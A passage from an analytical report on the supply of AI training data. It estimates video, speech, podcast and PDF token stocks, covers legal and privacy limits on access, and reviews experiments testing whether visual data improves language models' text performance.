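Epoch AI's interpretation fits the evidence better. The other 93% of traffic includes visits to search engines, shops, newspapers and email, which hold little video. Dividing by 0.07 assumes that a visit to any of these sites represents as much stored video as a visit to YouTube. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be exactly true, but they consider the result generous because they think other platforms are unlikely to hold more varied and useful video than it implies. The true multiple is above one, since TikTok also holds video, but a multiple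 of 14 would require about a dozen other stocks as large as YouTube's.

### Why the same data looked both negligible and important

In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that the world did not have enough images and video to prevent a shortage of training data. In August, Epoch AI, where most of them worked, wrote that image, video and audio data would make a moderate contribution, "plausibly tripling" the data available, even though the group's estimate for images and video had fallen from 1,650 trillion tokens to about 400 trillion. The August estimate was based on 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, at 22 tokens per image or second.

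The conclusions differ because the two analyses address different questions. The June paper estimates when developers will run out of data. If training sets grow 2.4 times a year, adding 1,650 trillion image and video tokens to the 510 trillion of the indexed web delays that date by about 20 months, provided that developers can filter and reuse visual data as they do text. Even if video alone supplies 4,050 trillion tokens, as the stated 30 tokens per second would imply, the delay is only about two years and seven months, so the inconsistency in the video total has little effect on the paper's conclusion.

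In its August analysis, Epoch AI estimates how large a training run could be in 2030. If the stock of visual data is twice the size of the text stock, adding it triples the data available. Under the compute-optimal rule, computation rises with the square of the data, so three times the data supports nine times the computation, which Epoch AI rounds to ten. Epoch AI also reports that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing fourfold every year. At that pace, developers would use up a ninefold increase in about 19 months.

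Epoch AI's central figures also don't reach a tripling. Adding 440 trillion tokens to 500 trillion gives slightly less than twice as much data. To triple it, images and video would have to add 1,000 trillion tokens, which requires 50 tokens per image or second instead of 22. Adding the 50 to 100 trillion tokens from audio would still not be enough. Epoch AI may have meant an average over its full range of 2 to 290, in which a few high values pull the average well above the central guess.

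Its final estimate, which also allows for filtering and repeated training, runs from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. To show how the top of this range could come about, Epoch AI combines several favourable assumptions:

- The indexed web holds 2,000 trillion tokens of text.
- There are 40 trillion images and seconds of video, each worth 100 tokens, which adds 4,000 trillion.
- The combined stock doubles by 2030, and developers keep a fifth of it.
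- They train on what remains ten times.

The product is 24,000 trillion, which Epoch AI rounds to 20,000 trillion. The low end of the range is about the total that Villalobos and colleagues expected from text alone. Based on these estimates, pictures could add almost nothing, or many times more than all the text on the web.

Both analyses also count only what people have already recorded. Villalobos and colleagues point out that video is much easier to produce on purpose than text. Manufacturers made about 7 billion image sensors in 2020. If every one of them recorded for a year, they would capture 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds of video, over a thousand times the estimated stock of online video. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would write about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. A company that needs footage of warehouses or kitchens can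 install cameras, though it is unclear how much a model would learn from each additional hour of the same kitchen.

### What is worth keeping

Most YouTube videos are very different from the ones people usually watch. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) reports that nearly 30% of the videos researchers watched from the first random sample were about video games. Others were still photographs with simple effects, recorded Zoom meetings, and three-second clips of ceremonies with barely audible sound. In the later four-language sample, the median English video had 38 views.

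Videos that few people watch may still be useful for training. Omdia found that the least-watched 99% of videos account for only 9% of viewing time, but people choose videos for entertainment, and a model may learn more about objects from a dull clip of someone repairing a tap than from a music video with a billion views. Developers who filtered by popularity would discard much of the footage of ordinary life that makes video interesting as data. Game footage is also hard to classify, because it shows movement and its consequences very clearly, but the game's programmers chose the physics.

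Repetition is a more serious problem, and it is worse than one would expect from the number of short clips. The English videos measured by McGrady and colleagues had a mean length of 635 seconds and a median of 119, so a small number of long videos must account for much of the footage. About 12% ran for more than 20 minutes. Even if every other video were as long as its length band allows, those shorter videos would contribute only 253 seconds to the 635-second mean, so videos of more than 20 minutes must hold at least 60% of all English footage. Videos of a minute or less made up 40% of the sample but held at most 2.5% of the footage.

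Most of the trillions of seconds of video on YouTube therefore come from long recordings. In recordings of meetings, lectures or game sessions, the picture may barely change for minutes at a time. Counting every second as a separate image suits a fast-cut film much better than recordings like these.

Copies further reduce the amount of distinct video. Some channels reupload other people's videos, and popular clips move from one platform to another, so adding up the platforms' totals counts them more than once. A growing share of new video also comes from AI models. In April 2024, 0.5% of the TikTok posts that Steel and colleagues collected carried the platform's AI-generated label, and they found other AI-generated posts without one. By December 2025, more than a million channels a day were using YouTube's AI creation tools, and Omdia lists AI-generated content among the causes of the platform's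 recent growth. Using AI to improve a video's lighting barely affects its value as a record of the world, but a model trained on fully generated scenes may learn another model's mistakes about how things move.

For text, filtering experiments suggested keeping 10 to 40% of deduplicated web pages. No figure for video is as well tested, but Nvidia published a rough guide in 2025 when it described the training data for Cosmos, its family of world models (models that predict how a scene will change). Nvidia extracted about 100 million clips of 2 to 60 seconds for pretraining from 20 million hours of raw video. Even if every clip lasted a full minute, they would total 1.7 million hours, or 8% of the raw video. Nvidia wanted footage that shows physical movement, so a developer with other aims might keep more.

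If filtering leaves the same share of YouTube's 8.8 trillion seconds as it does of text, between 0.9 and 3.5 trillion seconds remain. At 30 tokens per second, that is 26 to 106 trillion text tokens. Training on them five times, as Villalobos and colleagues allow for text, would raise the effective stock to between 130 and 530 trillion, which is comparable with the roughly 400 trillion shown in their charts for public text. At 3 tokens per second, though, the range falls to between 13 and 53 trillion, and at 1,024 it rises to between 4,500 and 18,000 trillion. While the conversion rate is this uncertain, better filtering can't settle whether YouTube's effective stock is comparable with that of public text.

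### Who has access

Only a company that could use all of YouTube would have the full 8.8 trillion seconds available, and only Google comes close. Google owns YouTube, and Omdia analyst Daoud Jackson, quoted by Advanced Television, calls YouTube's videos the backbone of the video training data for Google's Gemini models. YouTube tells journalists who want to use a clip that channel owners control the rights to what they post. But by uploading, owners also grant YouTube a broad licence to use the video in its business.

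YouTube's terms of service forbid other developers from downloading videos automatically without permission, with an exception for search engines. In December 2024, YouTube began letting channel owners allow outside companies to train on their videos, but the setting is off by default. Since most channels belong to people who post a few clips for family or friends, few owners are likely to have looked for it.

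Some developers seem to have used YouTube videos without permission. McGrady and colleagues recount a New York Times investigation from April 2024 that found OpenAI and Google had both turned to YouTube for language data. According to the newspaper, OpenAI built its speech recognition program Whisper to process YouTube videos in bulk. Although the two companies wanted the words, anyone who wants the images has to obtain the same files.

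Channel owners have responded with lawsuits. In January 2026, the company behind the comedy channel h3h3 and the owners of two golf channels sued Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat. They allege that Snap trained AI models on collections of YouTube clips meant for academic research and got around YouTube's technical barriers to download them. They had already brought similar cases against Nvidia, Meta and ByteDance.

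Two American rulings in June 2025, both about books, suggest how such cases might go. Judge William Alsup held that fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, covered Anthropic's use of books to train its models but not its library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that authors with better evidence might often win.

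If other courts reason as Alsup did, a developer could be free to train on a video and still be liable for how it obtained the file. That distinction matters more for YouTube than for most of the web, because YouTube streams its videos and tries to prevent downloads, while an ordinary web page sends its text to anyone who opens it. Chhabria's reasoning would matter most for models that generate video, because they can compete directly with the people whose footage they were trained on. It would be harder to show that a chatbot trained on cooking videos harms the market for those videos.

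Epoch AI expects copyright to have little effect on the total supply of data. It argues that individual authors can rarely prove that a company trained on their work or afford to sue, and that large publishers can sell licences. This argument is about text and is weaker for video. Video's individual owners are just as scattered, but nearly all of them use a handful of platforms, each of which can block bulk downloads, sue on its own account or keep the data for its own models. As with text on closed platforms, no single training run is likely to include all the video, because rivals such as Google and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, hold separate archives and can't count on access to each other's.

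Privacy further limits which videos developers can use. The random samples of YouTube leave out videos that are private or reachable only through a link. Even public videos can raise privacy problems. Steel and colleagues trained a program to detect children in TikTok videos and estimate that 18% show at least one child (95% interval 13 to 25%). Many of the people in the other videos never agreed to appear in a training set either. Users also later delete or hide nearly half of what they post on TikTok, so a developer who collects every video soon after it is posted will end up holding many that their owners have since withdrawn.

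The largest video training sets that developers have described are small compared with these stocks. Nvidia's 20 million hours are less than 1% of the footage on YouTube. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a video model it released in 2025, on a little over a million hours. Google may well have used much more. At 30 tokens per second, Nvidia's entire raw collection of 72 billion seconds would be equivalent to about 2 trillion text tokens, and the clips it kept for pretraining would be equivalent to at most 0.2 trillion. The largest disclosed text sets contain more than 30 trillion tokens.

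## How much new text can be extracted from speech and scanned pages?

Transcribing all the speech in online video would probably yield 5 to 25 trillion tokens of text. PDFs would add several trillion more, about 3 trillion of which are already in an open dataset. This would help a single developer a great deal, since Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, but it is small compared with the 510 trillion on the indexed web. Machine-written descriptions of pictures could supply far more words, though many of them would come from the describing model's earlier training rather than from the pictures.

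### Speech in online video

People speak 100 to 160 words a minute, according to Villalobos and colleagues. At 0.8 words per token, that gives

100 ÷ 60 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 2.1 tokens per second

160 ÷ 60 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 3.3 tokens per second

An hour of continuous speech contains 7,500 to 12,000 tokens, about as many as a long magazine article. That is roughly two to three tokens per second, which is below the researchers' own upper limit of four or five.

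If someone were talking in every one of the roughly 10 trillion seconds of online video, transcripts would contain 21 to 33 trillion tokens. The true share is uncertain. Music, silent clips and much of the game footage lower it, while lectures and recorded meetings raise it. The calculation below assumes, without any measurement behind it, that between 25 and 75% of the footage contains speech:

Low: 10 trillion × 0.25 × 2.1 ≈ 5 trillion tokens

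High: 10 trillion × 0.75 × 3.3 ≈ 25 trillion tokens

The transcripts would contain 1 to 5% as much text as the indexed web, or between a seventh and two thirds as much as Alibaba's training set. If developers filtered them as they do web pages, keeping 10 to 40%, they would have between 0.5 and 10 trillion tokens left. Some of that would repeat existing text, because newsreaders read from scripts and many channels repost other people's videos.

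New recordings add little text compared with the growth in training sets. YouTube and TikTok together gain a little under 2 trillion seconds of lasting public video a year, which on the same assumptions is 1 to 5 trillion tokens. A training set of 36 trillion tokens that grows 2.4 times a year needs another 50 trillion in the first year.

### Podcasts and other audio

Epoch AI estimates that the internet also has 0.5 to 1 trillion seconds of public audio, not counting the soundtracks of videos. Much of it is podcasts. One index lists 143 million episodes averaging about 40 minutes, or 350 billion seconds in total, while Spotify's 100 million songs add 24 billion seconds. Podcasts are mostly talk, so transcribing them all would yield roughly 0.7 to 1.2 trillion tokens. Even if all public audio were speech, it would yield at most 3.3 trillion tokens.

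Epoch AI nevertheless counts this audio as 50 to 100 trillion tokens. Its estimate is based on audio encoders that use up to 1,500 bits per second, or about 94 tokens per second at 16 bits per text token. A transcript has two or three tokens per second, and the other 90 or so represent the speaker's voice, the music and the background noise. The estimate may suit a model that learns from sound directly, but it is about 30 to 45 times the number of text tokens that transcription would produce.

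In the same analysis, Epoch AI underestimates how much text podcasts could provide. It suggests transcribing the 30 million podcasts recorded in one year and puts the yield at 2.7 billion tokens, assuming 10 minutes per podcast and 3 tokens per second. Those assumptions give 54 billion tokens, which is still under 0.2% of Alibaba's training set.

Private speech is a larger source. Epoch AI estimates that ten years of WhatsApp voice notes would total 1 to 10 trillion seconds. That may be as much as all online video, and it contains far more speech per second. But using these messages would raise the same privacy and legal problems as using private text messages.

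### How a recording becomes training text

Speech recognition software such as OpenAI's Whisper first converts audio into a chart of how loud each pitch is at each moment. A neural network then writes the words one token at a time, based on the chart and the words it has already written. The language patterns it learned in training help it distinguish "their" from "there". They also make its mistakes hard to spot, because the network tends to replace sounds it can't recognize with something plausible. An unusual surname may come out as a common word, and silence or music can produce sentences nobody spoke.

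Even a perfect transcript leaves out information. "Attach this to that one" makes sense only to someone who can see the speaker's hands, and a plain transcript of a meeting doesn't show who is talking. Text on the screen can fill some of the gaps, but it usually adds much less text than the speech. If a lecturer shows 30 slides of 50 words each in an hour, the slides add about 1,900 tokens to the 7,500 or more in the speech, and some of that text may already be in the transcript because lecturers often read their slides aloud.

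### What OpenAI took from YouTube

OpenAI ran short of text in late 2021, according to OODA Loop's *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for A.I*. A New York Times investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, cites unnamed sources who said an OpenAI team responded by transcribing more than one million hours of YouTube videos and using the text to train GPT-4. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped collect the videos. Some employees had discussed whether this might break YouTube's rules.

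Five people also told the newspaper that Google had transcribed YouTube videos for its own models. Google replied that it trains on some YouTube content under agreements with the creators. OpenAI replied that it curates a unique dataset for each of its models, which neither confirms nor denies the account.

A million hours sounds like a lot of data, but it contains surprisingly little text:

1,000,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2.1 to 3.3 tokens ≈ 7.5 to 12 billion tokens

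Villalobos and colleagues infer from estimates of GPT-4's computing power that it trained on about 13 trillion tokens. The transcripts would then be less than 0.1% of the total, and even transcripts of ten million hours would be under 1%. OpenAI may have wanted the transcripts for their style. The newspaper describes them as "conversational text", and people explain things differently aloud than in writing. OpenAI could also have trained on them several times. But its use of them is poor evidence that transcripts can replace web text in bulk.

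A million hours is also only about 0.04% of the footage on YouTube. Google could transcribe the rest, but other developers would have to get around YouTube's rules. Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over OpenAI's video generator, quotes an interview in which YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said these rules forbid downloading transcripts as well as video. The video creator David Millette sued OpenAI and Google over the transcription of YouTube videos, according to MLex's *Litigation over YouTube user claims around transcribing videos to train AI*. The plaintiffs in the OpenAI case stopped defending their state-law claims in February 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Millette plaintiffs don’t oppose dismissal of their state law claims v. OpenAI* (2025).

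### Reading PDFs and scanned pages

Documents are easier to obtain than YouTube videos, and the best-described collection is *FinePDFs* (2025) from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Hugging Face had already used up Common Crawl's ordinary web pages to build FineWeb, the 15-trillion-token dataset that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues describe in *The FineWeb Datasets*. PDFs make up only about 0.6% of the files in Common Crawl, but they tend to be long reports, manuals and papers.

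Many of the PDFs in Common Crawl were incomplete because, until 2025, it cut files off at one megabyte. This affected about a quarter of the PDFs in one 2023 crawl but only 2% of the web pages. Hugging Face tried to download 303 million of the truncated files again and retrieved 162 million. A larger share of the links from older crawls were dead.

Extracting text from a PDF is difficult because the file is a list of drawing instructions, such as where to put each letter and line. It may not record which column comes first or which numbers belong to the same row of a table. If the file came from a word processor, software can copy the letters and work out their order from the layout. A scan contains only a picture of the page, so a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) has to transcribe it.

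A vision-language model handles complicated layouts better but costs more. Hugging Face couldn't afford to run one on all 1.29 billion files, so it trained a small classifier to pick out the scans. The classifier sent 29% of the files to the vision-language model RolmOCR and the rest to cheaper software. Of the files that produced usable output, 26% had gone through RolmOCR.

Most of the files in FinePDFs already contained digital text, and only about a quarter had their text extracted from images. If that quarter holds a proportional share of the dataset's 3 trillion tokens, about 0.8 trillion tokens came from images.

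A richer developer could read every page as an image. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Rangapur and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this costs over $6,240 per million pages with GPT-4o, and presents an open 7-billion-parameter model as a cheaper alternative. Hugging Face's system read about five pages per second on one Nvidia H100 chip. At 1,000 tokens per page, extracting a trillion tokens would cost about $6.2 million with GPT-4o, or take 1,000 H100s a little over two days. Large AI companies spend far more than this on training, so they are more likely to be limited by the supply of unread pages than by the cost of reading them.

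### Errors and filtering

The two extraction methods fail in different ways. Copying text out of the file can scramble tables and scatter chart labels through the prose. RolmOCR sometimes repeated the same words until it reached its length limit, so Hugging Face added a check that stopped it early. On about 0.1% of pages, which were blank or mostly pictures, it also generated fluent prose that appeared nowhere in the document. This invented text always began with "The", so the team could find the suspect pages with little computation and have a second vision-language model check them.

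Filtering then removed most of the collection. The table shows how many English documents remained after each step.

| Step | English documents left (millions) |
|---|---|
| Text extracted and language identified | 583 |
| Exact copies removed | 364 |
| Spam removed | 313 |
| Near-copies removed | 207 |
| Most educational tenth or so | 23 |

The software finds near-copies by estimating what share of their short word sequences two documents have in common. It missed hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records from a single website, probably because each contained different names. The spam consisted mostly of fake previews stuffed with keywords to attract people looking for free books. A large model scored about 300,000 samples for spam, and a small model was trained to predict those scores, which made it practical to check every document. The educational filter worked the same way.

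Hugging Face also tried filtering documents by how cleanly their text had been extracted. Discarding the worst 64% barely improved the models trained on the rest, whereas keeping the most educational 6.5% helped more than any other filter. Moderate extraction errors may therefore matter less than a document's subject and style. However, the extraction filter could also have thrown out useful documents, such as papers full of equations that extract badly, and this loss could have hidden a benefit from cleaner text.

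The PDF Association reports that the finished dataset has about 3 trillion tokens in 475 million documents and 1,733 languages, including an educational subset of over 350 billion tokens. An earlier PDF collection, CCpdf, indexed only about 1.1 million documents. Hugging Face says the Allen Institute for AI has since built its own PDF collection for its Olmo 3 models without using Common Crawl.

### How PDFs compare with web text

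Hugging Face tested FinePDFs by training models with 1.67 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens each, close to the compute-optimal ratio, and changing only the dataset. FinePDFs alone did about as well as a strong mixture of filtered web text. Combining the two in the right proportions beat Nemotron-CC v2, which Hugging Face considered the best existing dataset. The educational subset of FinePDFs also beat Nemotron-CC v2 without any web text, and adding that subset to the web mixture gave the best result. In separate tests in other languages, PDFs did better than Hugging Face's own web dataset in all but Russian.

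These results make it unlikely that text from PDFs is a poor substitute for web text. But Hugging Face was testing its own dataset, and it averaged the datasets' rankings across tasks, which hides how large the differences were. It also did not test the scanned documents separately. Each model was trained on only a small fraction of FinePDFs, so the tests measure the average quality of the text, not how much 3 trillion extra tokens would help a developer who has already trained on 30 trillion.

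PDFs have a clear advantage in teaching a model to work with long documents, which are rare on the web. The longest 5% of documents in FinePDFs have at least 68,000 characters, compared with 11,000 to 13,000 in the web datasets.

### How much text this adds up to

FinePDFs covers only Common Crawl. The indexed web holds about four times as much text, so if PDFs are equally common in the rest of it, PDFs across the whole indexed web would supply about 12 trillion tokens.

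Nobody knows how much printed material remains unscanned, but library holdings give a rough idea. The NZ Herald describes three trillion words as roughly twice what Oxford University's Bodleian Library holds, which implies that the library holds about 1.5 trillion words, or 1.9 trillion tokens. Other great libraries would each add less, because they own many of the same books. Harvard has released Institutional Books, a collection of scanned books that Hugging Face describes as smaller than the datasets drawn from the web.

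| Source | Trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| Speech in online video, before filtering | 5 to 25 |
| Podcasts, before filtering | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| PDFs, after removing copies | 3 to 12 |
| One library the size of the Bodleian | 1.9 |
| Total | 11 to 40 |

The top of this range is slightly larger than Alibaba's training set, so obtaining all of this text might double what a developer trains on. No developer can obtain all of it, because most of the speech is on YouTube.

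For the industry as a whole, the effect is modest even on generous assumptions. If a quarter of the text on the indexed web is good enough to train on, and all 40 trillion of these tokens are too, the usable stock would grow from about 128 trillion tokens to 168 trillion. With demand growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, developers would use up the extra tokens in less than four months.

### Machine-written descriptions

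Transcription can produce only as many words as people have spoken or printed, but descriptions of pictures have no such limit. If a model wrote 100 tokens about each of the 10 trillion images that Epoch AI counts, it would produce 1,000 trillion tokens, twice the text on the indexed web. A model with 7 billion parameters, using two operations per parameter for each token, would need 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations to write them, somewhat more than DeepSeek used to train its largest model. Processing the images would take additional computation.

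Doubling the length of every image description would double the number of tokens without adding any pictures. The amount of text that comes from the images is what matters, and RolmOCR's fabrications show how small it can be. Given a blank page with decorative handwriting, RolmOCR wrote three paragraphs about how a network of connections symbolizes the complexity of modern society. The page contained no such network. All the content came from RolmOCR's earlier training, and a new model trained on those paragraphs would learn nothing about the page.

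Ordinary descriptions mix the two sources. Suppose a model writes, "A golden retriever, a breed developed in Scotland, is lying on a blue rug." The dog and the rug come from the photograph, while Scotland comes from text the model has already read. One way to separate them is to adapt the method that Henighan and colleagues used on captions, and calculate for each word

ln p(word, given the picture and the earlier words) − ln p(word, given only the earlier words)

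In an invented example, if the picture raises the probability of "retriever" from 0.001 to 0.5, it contributes ln 500, or about 6.2 nats. If "Scotland" has a probability of 0.9 with or without the picture, the picture contributes nothing to that word. Adding up the contributions to each word gives the picture's contribution to the whole description. The total doesn't measure whether the description is correct, since a blurry photograph of a wolf might also make "retriever" more likely.

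The strongest argument for descriptions is that they can record things people see but rarely write down, such as which way a plumber turns each part of a tap. A text-only model trained on a description of the repair video could then learn something new. But the model writing the description may identify the tap and the wrench, then fill in the steps from repair manuals in its training data instead of the video. Its mistakes are also harder to catch than a transcriber's, because there is no correct text to compare them with.

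To measure the benefit of using videos, a developer could have one model write two collections of equal length, one describing real videos and the other based only on their titles, then train a new model on each. If the model trained on the video descriptions predicted human-written text better, the improvement would have to come from the videos, since the same model wrote both collections.

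## Does adding images or video to training improve a model's grasp of text?

In the best-controlled experiments, adding images or raw video to training raises or lowers text loss by about 1% or less. In the strictest experiment, the content of the images had no measurable effect on how well models predicted ordinary text, though it did seem to help the largest model answer written questions about mazes, routes and stacks of blocks. Developers can therefore add visual data without much harm to a model's grasp of text, but they can't rely on it to make up for missing text.

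### What a fair test holds constant

If a finished language model does better on a reading test after further training on captioned photographs, the photographs may not be the cause. The captions contain new text, and extra training on any data might have helped. The model had also learned a great deal before the photographs were added, which makes it hard to tell what it learned from them.

For this last reason, the most informative experiments use native multimodal pretraining, also called early fusion, which trains one model from scratch on text and visual data together. In late fusion, the older and cheaper practice, developers add visual data to a model already trained on text.

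The two models being compared must also train on the same text. If one also trains on visual data, any improvement in its text loss must come from that data or from the extra computation. If both models instead use the same amount of computation, the text-only model trains on more text. That comparison is relevant only to a developer who still has unused text.

The text that accompanies images is the hardest thing to control for. Caption data pairs single images with short descriptions, and interleaved data consists of web documents with images placed among the text, so a model trained on either kind also reads extra text. Researchers can get around this by using video without words, or by keeping the text and removing the images.

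### Adding half a trillion visual tokens

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University, including Yann LeCun, tested video without words as training data. Their standard model, which used about 1.5 billion parameters per token, was trained to predict the next token of text and to reconstruct images and video frames to which the researchers had added random noise. It therefore had to predict what pictures look like as well as interpret them.

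The text-only model trained on 520 billion tokens of web text. The other models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens from raw video, captioned web images, or a mixture that also included footage labelled with actions.

Of the three models trained on mixed data, the one trained on text and raw video predicted text best. It matched or slightly beat the text-only model on web text set aside from the training collection. Adding captioned images made predictions worse, and the full mixture did slightly worse than text alone. On Notes, an in-house collection that differs more from the training text, all three did worse than the text-only model.

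Even the small benefit is uncertain, because the multimodal models trained on twice as many tokens as the text-only model, and some of the improvement could have come from the longer training. By the estimate C = 6ND (six operations per parameter per token), the multimodal models used about 9 × 10²¹ operations and the text-only model about 5 × 10²¹.

Tong and colleagues suspected that captions did harm because they differ from ordinary writing. To check, they took 100,000 samples from each collection, used another model to turn each sample into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the distance between each collection's average and the web text's average. The distance was 0.196 for the original web captions, 0.215 for captions from the photo agency Shutterstock, and 0.286 for captions that a model had rewritten. The more distant captions did more damage, especially on Notes.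 This comparison covers only three collections, but the explanation fits the better result for video, which added no words to the training data. The explanation also counts against using machine-written descriptions as a source of text, since the rewritten captions were the least like ordinary prose.

Most of these models processed images with SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on images paired with text. The encoder could have given them some knowledge of language, which would undermine the claim that they learned from scratch. But Tong and colleagues got the best text perplexity of all the options they tried when they used raw pixels instead, so the encoder is unlikely to explain the results.

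They also compared models at a fixed budget of 10²¹ operations. Some were mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks and send each token through only a few of them. The others were dense models, which have no such pool of subnetworks. The last column converts the perplexities into changes in text loss.

| Model and test text | Perplexity, text only | Perplexity, text and visual data | Change in loss |
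|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, web text | 13.6 | 13.3 | −0.9% |
| Dense, Notes | 23.8 | 23.7 | −0.1% |
| Mixture-of-experts, web text | 12.0 | 12.3 | +1.0% |

On web text, visual data helped the dense model about as much as it hurt the mixture-of-experts model. Both effects were small compared with that of switching from the dense text-only model to the mixture-of-experts one, which cut the loss by almost 5%. The mixture-of-experts result is probably more relevant to large models, because developers such as DeepSeek now use that design. If the budget of 10²¹ operations includes the work done on visual tokens, the multimodal models were trained on less text than the text-only models, which makes coming within 1% of them a respectable result.

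### Replacing the pictures with blanks

In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed the images from training data but kept the accompanying text. The researchers, at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, trained six pairs of mixture-of-experts models from scratch, ranging from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for any one token). Every model trained on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion multimodal tokens from captioned images and interleaved documents.

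The two models in each pair differed only in whether they received images. For a web page with a photograph of a lighthouse and a sentence about its height, one model received the photograph as a series of visual tokens, followed by the sentence. The other received the same number of identical blank tokens, followed by the same sentence. Both processed the same words in the same order, used the same computation, and were trained only to predict words.

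Wu and colleagues then compared each pair's loss on text that came without images:

gap = (loss with blanks − loss with pictures) ÷ loss with pictures

A positive gap means the pictures helped. Across all the model sizes and amounts of training compared, the gap ranged from −0.095% to +0.128% and averaged −0.006%.

The models did use the pictures. Replacing images with blanks raised the loss on the accompanying words by about 3.4% at the smallest computing budget and 8.1% at the largest. This gap grew by a factor of about 1.8 with each tenfold increase in computation. The models got steadily better at using a picture to predict the words beside it, but their predictions of ordinary text stayed the same.

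The experiment was also sensitive enough to detect a modest benefit. The curve that Wu and colleagues fitted to text loss has the form

L = 1.83 + K/C^0.198

where C is the computation spent on text and K is a constant. Starting from a loss of 2.3, an assumed but plausible value, 30% more computation on text would lower the loss by about 1%. That is eight times the largest gap they measured. If pictures did much of the work of additional reading, the difference should have been visible.

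This experiment is the most direct test of whether images can replace text, because the amount of text, the captions and the computation were all identical. But in Tong and colleagues' main comparison, the multimodal models trained for longer than the text-only model, and some of them trained on captions that it did not.

Benchmark scores show much the same pattern. The table gives average scores, in percent, on 15 general tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and on 15 text-only tests of spatial reasoning.

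| Active parameters | General, with pictures | General, with blanks | Spatial, with pictures | Spatial, with blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 21.95 | 21.96 | 15.41 | 15.10 |
| 128 million | 24.34 | 24.25 | 24.28 | 20.66 |
| 340 million | 30.03 | 29.25 | 25.01 | 25.03 |
| 590 million | 34.00 | 34.36 | 28.13 | 26.97 |
| 874 million | 36.96 | 36.64 | 30.27 | 29.05 |
| 3 billion | 46.33 | 45.75 | 44.25 | 39.87 |

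The general scores differ by less than a point at every model size. Scores on individual tests differ much more, and in both directions. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained with pictures scored 4.3 points higher on questions about social situations and 4.2 points lower on a set of hard reasoning problems. An average lead of 0.6 points is weak evidence of a real difference when individual test scores vary this much.

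The experiment has limits. The largest run took about 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek used for its largest model, and transfer might appear only at a greater scale. Wu and colleagues trained each model once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They used still images, which can't show how things move. The models also never had to predict the images, so training encouraged them to learn only what helped with the nearby words. Training a model to predict the next frame of a video might teach it more. But Tong and colleagues did train models to predict visual content, and text loss at 10²¹ operations changed by only about 1% in either direction.

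### Pictures or words?

The blank-token experiment can't show whether the words in captions and interleaved documents improve a model's grasp of text, because both models in each pair were trained on those words. Some of the same researchers had measured the combined effect of the words and images a few months earlier. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same 250 billion text tokens, with up to 75 billion multimodal tokens added. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks stayed about level.

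From the fitted curves, they estimated that a model trained on the mixture with the full 75 billion multimodal tokens would need 16.9% more total computation to match the loss of a text-only model. Adding those tokens to the original training run would take 30% more computation, so the mixture does slightly better than it would if the multimodal tokens were useless for text. Dividing 1.169 by 1.3 gives 0.90, so the mixed model could reach the same text loss with about 10% less computation spent on text.

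Replacing the pictures with blanks left text loss unchanged, so this saving probably came from the accompanying words. If so, the multimodal data served as a modest amount of extra text.

This seems to conflict with the harm that Tong and colleagues found from captions, but they used no interleaved documents, whose running text is much closer to ordinary web pages than captions are. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026), which fits exchange rates between kinds of data, places interleaved tokens between captions and plain text in their effect on text loss.

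### Spatial reasoning without pictures

The spatial tests are the best evidence that a model can learn something from pictures and then use it in text. In one, the model must find a path through a maze drawn with text characters. In another, it follows a series of moves across a grid and names the object at the end. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with pictures scored 4.4 points higher on average than the matching model trained with blank images.

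That final score probably overstates the advantage. Wu and colleagues tested the two models 13 times during training, and the average lead across them was only 1.9 points. On three of those occasions, the model trained with blanks was very slightly ahead. The last 25 billion tokens raised the other model's average from 38.6 to 44.3, and over two fifths of that gain came from one test of identifying shapes from their coordinates, where its score rose from 42 to 71.

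Pictures helped more consistently on some kinds of question than on others. Averaged over training, they added 2.9 points in localization (working out which object is where), 3.0 in navigation and 5.2 in symbolic planning. For spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense, the average difference was at most 0.6 points in either direction. Wu and colleagues suggest that pictures help most when a model has to track a whole arrangement as it changes, and less when it can rely on a rule or on knowledge from text.

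The only test of symbolic planning was Blocksworld, in which the model must list the steps for stacking separate blocks into a given tower. An answer is correct only if every step is possible and the tower is complete. The model trained with pictures succeeded 27.6% of the time, and the model trained with blanks succeeded 21.0% of the time.

The two models also failed in different ways. Out of 1,964 answers each, the model trained with blanks more often listed only possible steps but ended with a wrong or unfinished tower (1,121 answers against 523). The model trained with pictures more often tried something impossible, such as picking up a block with another on top of it (882 against 427). Pictures may have given it a better idea of the finished tower without making it much better at checking each step.

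Correct answers did not always come from sound reasoning. Wu and colleagues read all 12 models' answers to eight of the problems and found that only 13 of the 27 answers marked correct followed from a consistent argument. In one case, the model trained with pictures named the right destination even though its written directions included a wrong turn.

In the earlier study, too, models trained on the mixture did better on written questions about mazes and maps, and the advantage grew with model size. Those models were also trained on additional text, which might have described layouts and directions, but the blank-token experiment makes it more likely that the pictures themselves contributed to the improvement.

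### When visual data helps and when it competes

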